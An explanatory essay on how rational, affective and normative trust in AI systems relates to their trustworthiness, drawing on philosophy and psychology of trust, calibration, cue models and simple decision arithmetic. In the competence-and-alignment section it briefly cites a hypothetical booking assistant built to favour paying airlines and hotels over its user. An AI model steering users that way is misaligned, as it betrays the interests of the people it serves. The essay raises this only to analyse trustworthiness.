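# Rational, affective and normative trust in AI systems, and how each relates to trustworthiness

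## What are rational, affective and normative trust?

Trust in an AI system is a person's willingness to be vulnerable to what the system does because she expects it to do what she wants. Psychologists, philosophers, computer scientists and regulators all study it, for different reasons. Developers want people to adopt their products. Regulators and ethicists worry that people will rely on systems that don't deserve trust, or reject systems that would have helped them. Much of the vocabulary is older than the technology and comes from work on trust between people and later work on trust in automated machinery.

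Philosophers distinguish rational, affective and normative trust by what each is based on. A user has rational trust in an AI system when she has evidence that it performs well, and affective trust when she likes it or feels that it cares about her. She has normative trust when she thinks that the system, or the company behind it, has a duty to get things right, and expects it to do that duty. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) compares the three to examine whether AI is the kind of thing anyone can trust. A more practical question is which of these grounds lead people to trust the systems that deserve it, and the obvious guess is that only evidence does.

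Take a woman who swallows a blood-pressure tablet every morning and has now hurt her back. She asks a chatbot whether she can take a certain painkiller together with the tablet. The chatbot answers that she can, and she takes both. Her trust is her willingness to let her health depend on that answer. The chatbot's trustworthiness is whatever about it makes such trust warranted: chiefly, one would think, that it gets questions about medicines right and flags the ones it can't answer. It has those properties or lacks them whatever she happens to think. (Her own estimate of them, its *perceived trustworthiness*, may be wrong.)

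The definition of trust comes from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, who were writing about colleagues and managers. They defined trust as a willingness to take a risk, and treated taking the risk as a further step. The distinction matters because people often act on advice without trusting it. If it is Sunday night, the pharmacy is shut and her back hurts badly, the woman may take the painkiller even though she doesn't trust the advice. The philosopher Onora O'Neill made a similar point about public goods, which nobody can opt out of. When people have no choice, she argued, their actions are poor evidence of either trust or mistrust (O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*). Singh and Mayer, in *Toward a Scorecard (& Roadmap) for Trustworthy AI Implementations in Organizations*, object for the same reason to defining trust in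 AI as reliance on it. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, found research on coding assistants that used "trust" to mean the rate at which programmers accept suggested code, although many programmers use these tools while distrusting their accuracy.

Trust doesn't always match trustworthiness. In a passage Ryan quotes from *Autonomy and Trust in Bioethics*, O'Neill observes that deceivers often enough win trust, which she calls misplaced trust, and that trustworthy people often enough fail to get it, which she calls misplaced mistrust. The woman may believe a wrong answer because the chatbot sounds confident, or she may ignore a right one and lie awake in pain. Some of these mistakes are unavoidable because, as O'Neill put it in her lectures, people need trust only where they lack guarantees or proofs.

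Reliance is simpler than trust. To rely on something is to act on the prediction that it will perform, without any view about its motives or duties. Carolyn McLeod's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Trust* reports Richard Holton's version, in which relying on something means planning on the supposition that it will happen, which a person can do despite having doubts. People rely on alarm clocks in this way. According to McLeod, most philosophers hold that trust is reliance plus something else, and much of the debate is about what that is.

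### Ryan's three accounts

Ryan was arguing against the ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI that the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published in 2019. The group wanted people to be able to trust the technology itself, the designers and organisations behind it, and the wider set of people and processes around it. Ryan did not object to trusting people and organisations, but he thought trusting the technology was a mistake. To make his case, he took the main philosophical accounts of trust and asked whether AI could meet the conditions of each.

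On the *rational account*, for which he cites Guido Möllering, trusting someone is a calculation. The truster weighs the pros and cons and works out whether the other party will do what they are trusted to do, but it doesn't matter to her why they would do it. The woman with the bad back might reason that the chatbot gets most such questions right, that a mistake would probably do her limited harm, and that the alternative is a night without sleep. The philosopher Karen Jones called theories of this sort "risk-assessment views". The standard objection, which McLeod reports in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that they don't distinguish trust from mere reliance.

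On the *affective account*, which comes from Annette Baier and from Jones's early work, the truster counts on the other party's goodwill towards her. Jones adds that the trusted person must be "directly and favourably moved by the thought that we are counting on her". Ryan gives the example of a friend who keeps a secret. The friend is worthy of trust in this sense if he keeps quiet because he cares, but not if he does so to avoid getting into trouble, though the secret may be just as safe either way.

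On the *normative account*, which Ryan takes from O'Neill and Margaret Urban Walker among others, the truster expects the other party to do what it ought to do. To expect something in this sense is to hold the other party to a standard. A commuter who predicts that her train will be late can still expect the railway to run it on time, and can complain on that basis if it doesn't. This kind of expectation makes sense only towards a party that can understand it, choose whether to meet it, and take the blame for failing. Normative trust doesn't require affection. McLeod points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that a person can trust a stranger to be decent by supposing only that the stranger is committed to common decency.

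Ryan sets out the accounts as a list of components, paraphrased below. A is the truster, B is the trusted party and X is what A wants done.

| Component | Rational | Affective | Normative |
|---|---|---|---|
| A has confidence that B will do X | yes | yes | yes |
| A believes B competent to do X | yes | yes | yes |
| A is vulnerable to what B does | yes | yes | yes |
| A may feel betrayed if B fails | no | yes | yes |
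| B's motive | none required | goodwill towards A | a commitment to what B ought to do for A |

The betrayal row matters because betrayal separates trust from reliance, a distinction Baier had already drawn in this way. People are disappointed when a lift is out of order or a computer won't start, but it would be odd of them to feel betrayed. Ryan borrows an example from Nancy Potter to argue against the rational account. A sexist employer treats the women who work for him well, purely because he fears the law. They can predict his good behaviour with some confidence, so the rational account implies that they can trust him. Ryan thinks this is plainly wrong, and that they rely on him rather than trust him. He concludes that AI satisfies only the rational account, and that this account describes reliance, not trust.

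The table simplifies the philosophy behind it. Ryan allows that a person may combine all three accounts in deciding whom to trust, and that the components come in degrees. Several theories in McLeod's survey for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also don't fit neatly into the three columns. Zac Cogley holds that trusting someone includes believing that she *owes* us goodwill, which seems both affective and normative. Russell Hardin thinks trustworthy people act from self-interest, because they want to keep the relationship going. A chatbot company that wants to keep its subscribers would be an example. Hardin's theory therefore depends on motive, but the motive is neither goodwill nor duty. Katherine Hawley, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, denies that motives distinguish trust from reliance. Jones later gave up the goodwill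 theory because she decided that "goodwill" was either too narrow, if it meant friendly feeling, or so broad as to be meaningless. So it seems best to treat each column as a group of related but conflicting theories.

### From what trust is to what causes it

All of this concerns what trust is. Researchers can study what causes a given user to trust a given chatbot without settling that question. Mayer and colleagues recommended a similar separation. They complained that earlier researchers had failed to distinguish trust from its causes and effects. They fixed one definition of trust and listed its causes separately.

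Each of the three accounts can be treated in the same way, as describing a *factor*, meaning a ground on which a user may come to trust. A rational factor is evidence about how the system will perform. An affective factor is a feeling towards the system, or an impression that it cares about the user. A normative factor is an expectation that the system, or those answerable for it, will do what they ought to do. All three contribute to one attitude, the user's willingness to be vulnerable. On this usage, a user who goes by evidence alone still trusts the system, though Ryan would say that she only relies on it. They disagree about which attitudes should be called trust, but the causes of those attitudes are the same either way.

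Mayer and colleagues thought predictability was not enough to produce trust. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, but that doesn't make people more willing to bring him bad news. The definition already accounts for this case, because it requires the truster to predict something she wants. Their stronger example is a person who behaves well only because strong controls make him, much like Potter's employer. The prediction is then favourable, but it holds only as long as the controls do. A user who knew that would arguably still have a rational factor, though a conditional one.

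The question of what goes on inside the machine also matters less when we ask what causes people to trust it. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review of the psychology, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) grant that philosophers may be right to deny that AI can take part in a trusting relationship. But the evidence suggests that people treat it as though it could. The review cites a preprint whose participants thought it made sense to speak of trusting an AI, though not of trusting the moon or a number. This is stronger evidence about how people talk than about how they decide. Still, the woman's sense that the chatbot is concerned for her can raise her trust whether or not it actually is concerned.

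The word "affective" is used in slightly different senses. For Baier and Jones, the goodwill belongs to the trusted party, though Jones also described trust as an affective attitude on the truster's side. Everett and colleagues define affective trust as trust that comes from the truster's own emotional response. They also call it a "more irrational" expression of trust than the cognitive kind, and so partly prejudge whether feelings can be a good guide. The truster's feelings and the perceived goodwill can occur separately. The woman may find the chatbot soothing without believing that it cares about her, or she may conclude unemotionally that its makers built it to look after her interests. The definition of an affective factor covers both feelings and impressions of care, but a finding about one may not hold for the other.

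All three factors could easily apply in her case. She has asked the chatbot about medicines four times before, and its answers matched the leaflets when she checked, which is a rational factor. The reply begins with a kind word about her back, and she feels looked after, which is an affective factor. The app also carries the name of a hospital. She assumes that a hospital has a duty to check any medical advice it offers the public and expects that it has done so, which is a normative factor.

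Her likely reaction to a wrong answer helps to distinguish the three kinds of trust. If she relied only on the chatbot's track record, her trust was rational, and she has had bad luck and will think less of the chatbot next time. If she counted on the hospital, her trust was normative, and she has a grievance and somebody to take it to. If she trusted the chatbot because it spoke kindly, her trust was affective, and she may feel let down, or perhaps just foolish.

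A single sign can supply more than one factor. If the chatbot asks whether she has kidney trouble before answering, she may take the question as a mark of competence, as a mark of concern, or as something any responsible adviser is obliged to ask. The hospital's name is just as ambiguous. She may think that hospitals are usually right about medicines, or that this one will have checked the advice to avoid being sued. Both are predictions. She may also think that the hospital owes it to patients to check, which is a normative expectation. So a researcher who rewords a reply or adds a logo to it may not know which factor she has changed.

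### How other authors divide trust

Few psychologists who study trust use Ryan's three headings. One common scheme has only two, cognitive and affective trust. *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (Shang, Hsieh and Shah, 2024) applies McAllister's 1995 model of interpersonal trust to AI. In that model, cognitive trust concerns the other party's competence and reliability, and affective trust concerns emotional response and perceived benevolence.

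Mayer and colleagues identify three causes of trust. Ability is skill within a particular domain. Benevolence is how much the truster believes the other party wants to do her good, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is her perception that the other party sticks to principles she finds acceptable. Everett and colleagues favour Malle and Ullman's division of trust into performance trust and moral trust, where moral trust covers whether the system seems ethical and sincere.

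*Who to Trust, How and Why* (Duenser and Douglas, 2023) distinguishes four types of trust. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust. Rational trust is a deliberate calculation of the benefits, and affinitive trust is emotional. Procedural trust rests on rules and formal systems that limit risk.

| Division | Nearest to rational | Nearest to affective | Nearest to normative | Left over |
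|---|---|---|---|---|
| McAllister | cognitive trust | affective trust | no separate place | |
| Mayer and colleagues | ability | benevolence | integrity | propensity to trust |
| Everett and colleagues | performance trust | part of moral trust | part of moral trust | |
| Duenser and Douglas | rational trust | affinitive trust | procedural trust, in part | dispositional trust |

Benevolence and integrity don't fit neatly under either cognitive or affective trust, and integrity is the harder one to classify. Shang and colleagues cite two earlier studies that treat them differently. Kyung and Kwon, studying AI in preventive health, combined both into a measure of affective trust, while Shi, Gong and Gursoy counted both as cognitive and used a different scale for affective trust. Shang and colleagues also list integrity under cognitive trust in their introduction and, a little later, among the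 affective factors.

People judge someone's integrity partly by whether his deeds have matched his words, as Mayer and colleagues note, and that track record is evidence just as a run of correct answers is. They also judge whether his principles are acceptable, which is closer to a view about what he ought to do. That judgement doesn't fit naturally under either heading of a two-part scheme, so each author has to choose where to put it.

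Benevolence is also hard to classify as cognitive or affective. To build a questionnaire, Shang and colleagues wrote short scenarios about a human or an AI assistant and collected usable ratings from 151 people on 33 pairs of opposed adjectives. Factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which items people answer alike, gave one cognitive group and one affective group. The researchers then dropped six pairs that, by their tests, did not clearly belong to one group, including malicious/benevolent, harmful/well-intentioned and insincere/sincere. The finished scale has 18 cognitive pairs and 9 affective ones, and it omits some of the words closest to what Baier and Jones meant by goodwill.

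In the scheme that Everett and colleagues prefer, moral trust covers both goodwill and duty. For some purposes this does no harm. They cite a preprint on 20 AI systems in which performance was the stronger indicator of overall trust for some systems, such as Google Maps, and morality was the stronger one for others, such as autonomous killer drones. But goodwill and duty can conflict. Singh and Mayer give the example of a bank that uses AI to decide on mortgages, where the AI favours married applicants over single ones. A married couple who think this unfair may rate the system high on benevolence, since it favours them, and low on integrity. A single score for moral trust would hide the difference between these two ratings.

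Some of Duenser and Douglas's categories also span more than one of these kinds of trust. They hold that affinitive trust can grow when people perceive a technology as reliable, because reliability makes them feel safe. The woman's four correct answers would then affect her feelings as well as her calculations. Procedural trust can be both rational and normative. A user who learns that a chatbot complies with some set of rules may infer that it is less likely to fail, that somebody has accepted an obligation to her, or both. Duenser and Douglas also say that people can distrust a company whose values they dislike and still have rational trust in its products, so it matters whether a questionnaire asks about the product or the company.

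Dispositional trust and the propensity to trust that Mayer and colleagues include in their model are traits of the truster, and fit none of the three factors. They help explain why two people with the same chatbot and the same evidence trust it to different degrees, and why someone may trust a chatbot before knowing anything about it.

People's answers about two kinds of trust are closely related even when a questionnaire measures them separately. Shang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.78 between cognitive and affective trust, although they had written each scenario to raise or lower trust through only one of these routes. People who read that an assistant was skilled seem to have assumed that it was also kind, and vice versa. They may instead have simply chosen the positive end of every scale.

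## What does it mean for trust to track trustworthiness?

Trust tracks trustworthiness when changes in how trustworthy a system is cause people to trust it correspondingly more or less. A questionnaire can show how much people trust a chatbot and on what grounds, but whether they are right to trust it depends on the chatbot. Testing for tracking therefore requires an account of trustworthiness that is independent of what users believe, and a way to compare their trust with the system's trustworthiness.

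### Competence and alignment

*Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) divides trustworthiness into competence and alignment. An assistant is competent if it has the capabilities to do what it is supposed to do, and aligned if it fits the user's values and interests. In the paper's hypothetical example, a user thinks of her holiday-booking assistant as a trusted friend, but its makers designed it to favour airlines and hotels that pay for access. It could be very good at booking holidays and still not deserve her trust. The woman with the bad back needs a chatbot that is competent enough to get the interaction between her two medicines right, and aligned enough not to steer her towards a brand whose manufacturer pays the chatbot's owner.

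The chatbot can be aligned in this sense without caring about her. Manzini and colleagues use "alignment" to cover both benevolence and integrity, two of the three causes of trust that Mayer and colleagues identified. But they accept that AI systems lack the motives and commitments of a moral agent. So an assistant's alignment has to be a matter of how it behaves, which an outsider could check, at least partly, by looking at what it recommends.

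The developers may also lack the skill to build a safe assistant, or have interests that conflict with the user's. Manzini and colleagues hold that an assistant can be trustworthy only if its developers have the competence, motives and commitments to make it so. The requirement about motives seems too strong. A company that cares only about subscriptions could build a chatbot that serves the woman well, much as Potter's sexist employer treats his staff well. But a company can change its chatbot overnight with an update, so its motives greatly affect whether the chatbot keeps serving her well.

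It can be hard to tell whether competence or alignment has failed. Manzini and colleagues describe a medical assistant whose developers trained it on posts from a Reddit forum where non-experts discuss their health. Its advice sounds compelling but is unsafe. They count this as misalignment because the assistant has departed from its developers' goals, though a patient might call it incompetence.

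How trustworthy a system is also depends on what the user needs from it. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, describe two people who want an AI system to classify melanoma, a skin cancer, with 90 percent accuracy. The system reaches 95 percent on light skin and 80 percent on dark skin, so it meets the standard for the person with light skin but not for the person with dark skin. Users may also set different standards. A novice might be content with 85 percent accuracy, while an expert, who does better unaided, would want 95. A user can therefore make a system more trustworthy, though not more accurate, by asking less of it, just as a ladder that was too short becomes long enough when the job moves to a lower shelf.

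*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar point using the idea of a contract, an explicit or implicit agreement about what the system will do. A system is trustworthy *to* a contract if it can keep it, and it may be able to keep one contract but not another. The choice of contract affects whether feelings are good grounds for trust. Someone who uses a chatbot for company trusts it to be kind, so a kind reply is direct evidence that it can do what she trusts it to do. The woman with the bad back wants to know about medicines, and a kind reply is at best indirect evidence that the chatbot's information about them is accurate.

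Perceived trustworthiness is the user's estimate of all this. Schlicker and colleagues compare it to filling in a list of requirements. The user ticks the ones she thinks the system meets, crosses out the ones she thinks it fails, and leaves blank the ones she can't judge. Actual trustworthiness is the same list as somebody with perfect knowledge would fill it in. Most users will leave some blanks, and the woman probably doesn't know how the chatbot's owner makes money.

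### Calibration and resolution

In *Trust in automation*, a review of research on automated machinery, Lee and See (2004) describe several ways trust can match or fail to match what a system can do. One is *calibration*, the match between a person's level of trust and the system's capability. People who trust a system too much tend to misuse it. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. People who trust a system too little tend not to use it. Some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers, which undermined the controllers' potential benefits.

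*Resolution* is how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. It is poor when a large difference in capability makes only a small difference to trust. The invented figures below show what percentage of answers three users expect each of three chatbots to get right.

| User | Chatbot that is right 60% of the time | Chatbot that is right 75% of the time | Chatbot that is right 90% of the time |
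|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Ben | 70 | 85 | 100 |
| Chloe | 70 | 75 | 80 |

Ana is right on average but has no resolution, because she expects the worst chatbot to be as reliable as the best. Ben sees the differences between chatbots exactly but overtrusts every one by ten points. Chloe ranks them correctly but underestimates how far apart they are. The correlation between expected and actual reliability is 1 for both Ben and Chloe, so a researcher who reported only correlations would miss the errors in their estimates.

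The table oversimplifies slightly by putting trust and reliability on the same scale. Schlicker and colleagues object that it is unclear how a degree of trust could match a figure for accuracy. The three users have really given estimates of trustworthiness. Schlicker and colleagues propose that a person trusts a system once she has ticked enough items on her list, and how many are enough depends on how trusting she is by temperament. Even then, she may not act on her trust if the risk is high. Researchers can therefore check a user's estimate against the facts more easily than they can check her willingness to be vulnerable.

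People who trust readily can still judge trustworthiness well. Lee and See cite evidence that people with a high propensity to trust predicted others' trustworthiness better than people with a low one. They also report an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993) on automation whose reliability stayed constant. Participants who scored high for complacency detected 53.4 percent of its failures, compared with 18.7 percent for those who scored low. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to a particular system, though they say this needs more research.

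### Right by luck

Trust can match a system's trustworthiness without being caused by it. Jacovi and colleagues therefore call trust *warranted* if the system's trustworthiness produced it and *unwarranted* if something else did. Their example is a user who trusts a model because of its polished interface. A project with a large budget can afford both a good interface and a good model, so the two tend to go together, and her trust may happen to be at the right level. It is still unwarranted, because she would trust a worse model just as much if it had the same interface.

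They outline an experiment to measure this. The researcher measures a user's trust, makes the model better or worse, and then measures her trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. For example, the researcher could replace the model behind the woman's chatbot with a worse one while keeping the hospital's name and the kind words. Her trust would stay the same if it came from the kind words, but if it came from checking answers against the leaflets, it should fall as she goes on checking.

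Her four checks give her little evidence, though. Suppose that every answer has the same chance of being right, independently of the others. A chatbot that is right 95 percent of the time would pass all four checks with a probability of 81 percent. One that is right 60 percent of the time would pass with a probability of only 13 percent, so she would probably notice that it was unreliable. But one that is right 90 percent of the time would pass with a probability of 66 percent, and she could hardly tell it from the best. Her trust would be warranted, since a much worse chatbot would probably have lost it, but her trust would have poor resolution.

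The hospital's name is a harder case. If the hospital tests the chatbot and would withdraw its name from a bad one, then a worse chatbot would lose the name and therefore the woman's trust. Her trust would be warranted even if she had never checked an answer and just assumed that hospitals do their duty. Jacovi and colleagues allow for trust "by proxy", in which an expert's opinion of a system gives other people grounds to trust it. Their test depends only on whether a change in the system would change the user's trust, by whatever route, and doesn't mention rational, affective or normative factors.

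Taken literally, their definition is too broad. It counts trust as warranted if some change in the model's capability would change the trust, whether the trust would rise or fall. If the chatbot got worse by agreeing more often with what the woman hoped to hear, she might well trust it more. Tracking excludes this case because it requires trust to fall when trustworthiness falls.

A careful user can also be wrong through bad luck. Schlicker and colleagues distinguish an accurate assessment, which matches the system's actual trustworthiness, from a justified one, which is based on proper use of the signs the user has. Suppose the company replaced the model last night and told nobody. The woman's trust is as justified as it was yesterday, but it may now be inaccurate. Manzini and colleagues draw much the same distinction. They think actual trustworthiness is what ultimately matters, though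 in practice users have to rely on their evidence. A single correct or incorrect judgement is therefore weak evidence of whether trust tracks trustworthiness. Researchers need to compare many cases, or change the system and see how trust responds.

### How users estimate trustworthiness

Schlicker and colleagues' Trustworthiness Assessment Model starts from the fact that a user can't observe trustworthiness directly and has to infer it from *cues*, meaning any observable signs. Their examples include a system's outputs, its response time, a blue screen, a reported accuracy figure and a company's logo. They borrow from Funder's work on how people judge one another's personalities, and set four conditions for an accurate estimate of trustworthiness.

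1. *Relevance.* The cue has to correlate with actual trustworthiness. The woman's checked answers probably meet this condition.
2. *Availability.* The user must be able to get at the cue. The quality of the data used to train the chatbot might be very informative, but she has no access to it.
3. *Detection.* She has to notice the cue. A warning behind an inconspicuous link is available to her, but it does her no good if she never sees it.
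4. *Utilisation.* She has to interpret the cue correctly and give it the right weight. If she sees the warning and takes it for legal boilerplate, her estimate will still be wrong.

A cue can fail the first condition and still strongly influence trust. Schlicker and colleagues give the example of a human-like manner, which tends to increase trust even though developers could give it to any system, regardless of its capabilities. Their argument is about what developers could do, so experiments are needed to test whether warm chatbots are in fact more or less reliable than cold ones.

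Some cues come from other people, such as certificates and colleagues' recommendations. Schlicker et al. call these secondary cues. They save effort, and most people couldn't test a chatbot properly themselves. But a secondary cue can be false, like the fraudulent data in the Volkswagen emissions scandal, and even an honest one depends on the standards of whoever produced it. The hospital may have approved the chatbot for simple questions from healthy adults, but the woman, who takes blood-pressure tablets, may assume the approval covers people like her.

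The model descends from the *lens model* of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, which his student Kenneth Hammond applied to clinical judgement (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018, *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*). The Brunswik Society (2025) presents the lens model as a diagram, with the fact a person wants to know on one side, her judgement on the other, and the cues in between. The fact might be tomorrow's temperature or an applicant's future college grades. The line from each cue to the fact represents the cue's *validity*, which is how strongly it correlates with the fact. The line from the cue to the judgement represents its *weight*, which is how strongly it influences her judgement. The accuracy of her judgements is their correlation with the facts.

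People can judge well even when they have to rely on cues. Karelaia and Hogarth, in *Determinants of linear judgment*, analysed roughly five decades of lens-model studies and found fairly high accuracy on average. Those studies covered a wide range of tasks, so we can't assume the finding applies to trust in chatbots, where the cues may be worse or people may weight them badly.

### A worked example

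The lens model can be used to calculate how much a bad cue weakens the match between trust and trustworthiness. All the numbers in this example are invented. A user tries many chatbots and decides how far to trust each one using three cues, one for each kind of factor. Checked accuracy is the share of answers that held up when she looked into them. Warmth is how kindly the chatbot writes. Stated commitment is how firmly the company promises to act in its users' interests. The cues and trustworthiness are standardised, so each score is the number of standard deviations above or below the average chatbot. The cues are uncorrelated with one another.

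| Cue | Validity | Weight | Validity × weight | Weight squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked accuracy | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Warmth | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Stated commitment | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Total | | | 0.38 | 0.59 |

Her trust in a chatbot is the sum of its three cue scores, each multiplied by its weight. The covariance of trust with trustworthiness is the sum of the products in the fourth column, 0.38. Because the cues are uncorrelated, the variance of her trust is the sum of the squared weights, 0.59, and its standard deviation is the square root of that, about 0.77. Trustworthiness has a standard deviation of 1. So the correlation between the two is

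r = Σ(validity × weight) / √Σ(weight²) = 0.38 / 0.77 ≈ 0.49.

If a user's trust in chatbots and the chatbots' trustworthiness follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5, then when she compares two chatbots picked at random, the one she trusts more is the more trustworthy one about two times in three.

If she ignores warmth, the top of the fraction stays the same, the bottom falls to 0.58, and the correlation rises to about 0.65. She would then pick the better chatbot about 73 percent of the time. Warmth had made her less accurate because it made her trust vary for reasons unrelated to quality, even though the kind chatbots were no worse than the others. If the kinder chatbots did tend to be worse, with a validity of −0.3 for warmth, and she again gave warmth a weight of 0.5, the correlation would drop to about 0.30 and she would pick the better chatbot about 60 percent of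 the time.

A user who hasn't yet checked any answers has only warmth and stated commitment to go by. With the original validities, her trust would correlate with trustworthiness at only about 0.05. Stated commitment has some validity, but she gives it far more weight than its validity justifies. If the experienced user ignored both cues and relied on checked accuracy alone, her trust would correlate with trustworthiness at 0.70.

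Real cues are usually correlated, as the Brunswik Society points out. Suppose that well-funded companies make chatbots that are both warmer and more accurate, so that warmth correlates with checked accuracy at 0.4. Suppose also that warmth has no other connection with trustworthiness, which gives it a validity of 0.28. With the original weights, the user's trust now correlates with trustworthiness at about 0.59. Ignoring warmth would still raise that correlation to 0.65, because her checks already capture all the information that warmth provides. For a user who can't check accuracy, warmth is now a useful cue, but it would stop being useful as soon as low-budget chatbots became equally warm, because it was linked to accuracy only through funding.

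The arithmetic has several limits. Adding the same amount to her trust in every chatbot, or doubling all the weights, could ruin her calibration without changing the correlation. The correlation also doesn't show what caused what. Schlicker and colleagues think that people combine cues nonlinearly, so that a single cue or the order of the cues can shift the whole estimate. For instance, an early mistake may count for more than a later one. Above all, the example assumes that warmth has little or no validity of its own, so it can't be evidence that feelings are a poor guide.

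### Which chatbot, and which answer?

Once the user has chosen a chatbot, she also has to decide which of its answers to act on. As Schlicker and colleagues note, a user who reads that a system is wrong 5 percent of the time still has to work out whether the recommendation in front of her is one of the wrong ones. Lee and See make a related distinction. Trust has high *functional specificity* if it differs between the parts or functions of a system, and high *temporal specificity* if it changes with the system's performance from moment to moment. The crew of the Royal Majesty needed trust with high temporal specificity, whatever the navigation system's record on earlier voyages.

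Jacovi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that is right half the time on a task with two possible answers, which is no better than chance. If an explanation shows that the model does well on some kinds of case and badly on others, the user can anticipate when it will be right, even though its overall accuracy hasn't changed. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trust in a model's correctness concerns the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones. This goes a little far, because someone choosing between two chatbots also wants to know which is right more often.

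Trust can track accuracy across systems without tracking it across each system's answers, as two invented chatbots show. The first gets 90 answers in 100 right and delivers them all in the same confident tone. The second gets only 80 right, but it attaches a warning to 18 of its 20 wrong answers and to none of the right ones. A user who acts on all of the first chatbot's answers will make 10 mistakes. A user who disregards the second's answers with warnings will act on 82 and make 2 mistakes, though she will have to look elsewhere for the other 18. So a user whose trust tracked perfectly across the two systems would choose the first and could end up worse off.

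A cue may therefore be valid for one purpose and useless for the other. The hospital's name appears above every reply, so it may help the woman choose a chatbot but can't help her decide which of its answers to trust. The same goes for the chatbot's overall record, and for its kindness if it is equally kind every time. Warnings may help her pick out a chatbot's doubtful answers, but they don't help her choose between chatbots, because one that issues many warnings may be either more careful than its rivals or worse at the job.

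Much of the literature on explaining AI decisions aims to increase trust. Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, think this aim is too narrow. More trust helps people who would otherwise disregard correct answers, but it doesn't help people who accept wrong ones, who need to be able to spot reasons not to rely on the system. Peters and Visser propose that researchers measure trust and distrust separately, citing evidence that the two are related dimensions, not opposite ends of one scale. On that view, the woman could trust the chatbot a good deal and still be quick to doubt an answer that didn't mention her tablets.

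## How well does evidence of reliability guide users' trust?

A user who relies only on evidence still has to decide how reliable a system must be before she acts on its answers. In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, the sociologist Coleman compared the decision to trust with placing a bet. He thought a rational person considers only how much she could gain, how much she could lose and her chance of gaining. By trust he meant taking the risk itself, which Mayer and colleagues treat as a step that follows trust. His rule therefore concerns when acting on a chatbot's advice is worth the risk, whatever the user's attitude to the chatbot.

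Let G be what the user gains if the advice is right, L what she loses if it is wrong, and p the chance that it is right. If she acts on the advice, she gets pG − (1 − p)L on average, compared with nothing if she ignores it. That is a gain when

p / (1 − p) > L / G, or equivalently p > L / (G + L).

Suppose the woman with the bad back counts a good night's sleep as a gain of 1 and a bad reaction to the painkiller as a loss of 9. She should take the painkiller only if the chatbot's chance of being right is above 0.9. At 0.95 she would gain 0.5 on average, and at 0.85 she would lose 0.5. Coleman assumes that she neither likes nor dislikes risk for its own sake, but a cautious person would want a higher chance.

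In one of Coleman's examples, a Norwegian shipowner calls a merchant banker in London on a Friday afternoon and says he needs £200,000 within half an hour to free a ship from a repair yard. The banker arranges the payment with nothing in writing. He knows exactly how much he could lose, but less precisely what he could gain, which is the shipowner's future business. If that business were worth £10,000 to the bank (an invented figure), he would need to be more than 95 percent sure of getting the money back. He knows least about the chance of repayment. Coleman thought this was often the case, and that it is why people look for information before they trust.

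James (2001), in *On the Reliability of Trusting*, objects that the only alternative to trust in Coleman's model is walking away. In practice people can often check. Suppose the woman could phone a pharmacist who always knows the answer, and the trouble and waiting would reduce her payoff by c. She would then take the painkiller only if it was safe, for an average return of pG − c. This beats acting on the chatbot's answer alone if c is less than (1 − p)L, the average loss that the call prevents. With p at 0.95 and L at 9, the call is worth making if c is less than 0.45, a little under half the value of a night's sleep. So being able to check can raise the reliability a chatbot needs before it makes sense to act on its answer alone.

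The rule also takes the user's estimates of G, L and p as given, and other people can influence all three. *A perceptional view of the Coleman model of trust* describes how recruiters for network marketing persuade newcomers to see recruiting their friends and family as a benefit instead of a drawback. Once newcomers accept this view, joining is rational by Coleman's rule. A company that advertises how much time its chatbot saves and never mentions its mistakes could have a similar effect on its customers.

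### How much evidence is enough?

James also complains that Coleman doesn't explain where p comes from. The simplest way to estimate it is to check some answers and count how many are right. Suppose a user has no idea how reliable a chatbot is, so she starts with a uniform prior, which treats every rate of correct answers from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely. If she checks n answers and finds k correct, her estimate of the chance that the next one is right should be (k + 1) / (n + 2).

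When a loss is nine times as large as a gain, it takes nine right answers to make up for each wrong one, so the woman with the bad back needs an estimate above 0.9. If 27 of the first 30 answers are right, the estimate is 28/32, or 0.875. This is lower than the observed 90 percent because the formula allows for the possibility that the chatbot has been lucky. She would need another nine right answers in a row to get above 0.9. If all of the first 30 are right, the estimate is 31/32, or about 0.97, and she can take the painkiller.

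The table shows how many answers a user has to check, without finding a mistake, before it is worth acting on the next one.

| Loss from a wrong answer, if the gain from a right one is 1 | Chance of being right must exceed | Faultless answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 4 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 9 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 99 |

The woman has checked four answers, which gives her an estimate of 5/6, or 0.83. That would be enough if a bad reaction were only four times as bad as a good night's sleep is good.

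A uniform prior is arguably too harsh on a modern chatbot, since it treats one that is always wrong as being as likely as one that is always right. Suppose she had instead begun by expecting 19 right answers in 20, as firmly as if she had already checked 20 answers. The same four checks would then bring the estimate to 23/24, or 0.96, and she could take the painkiller. With so few checks, the estimate depends mostly on what she believed beforehand, which may come from little more than her general readiness to trust or an advertisement she saw.

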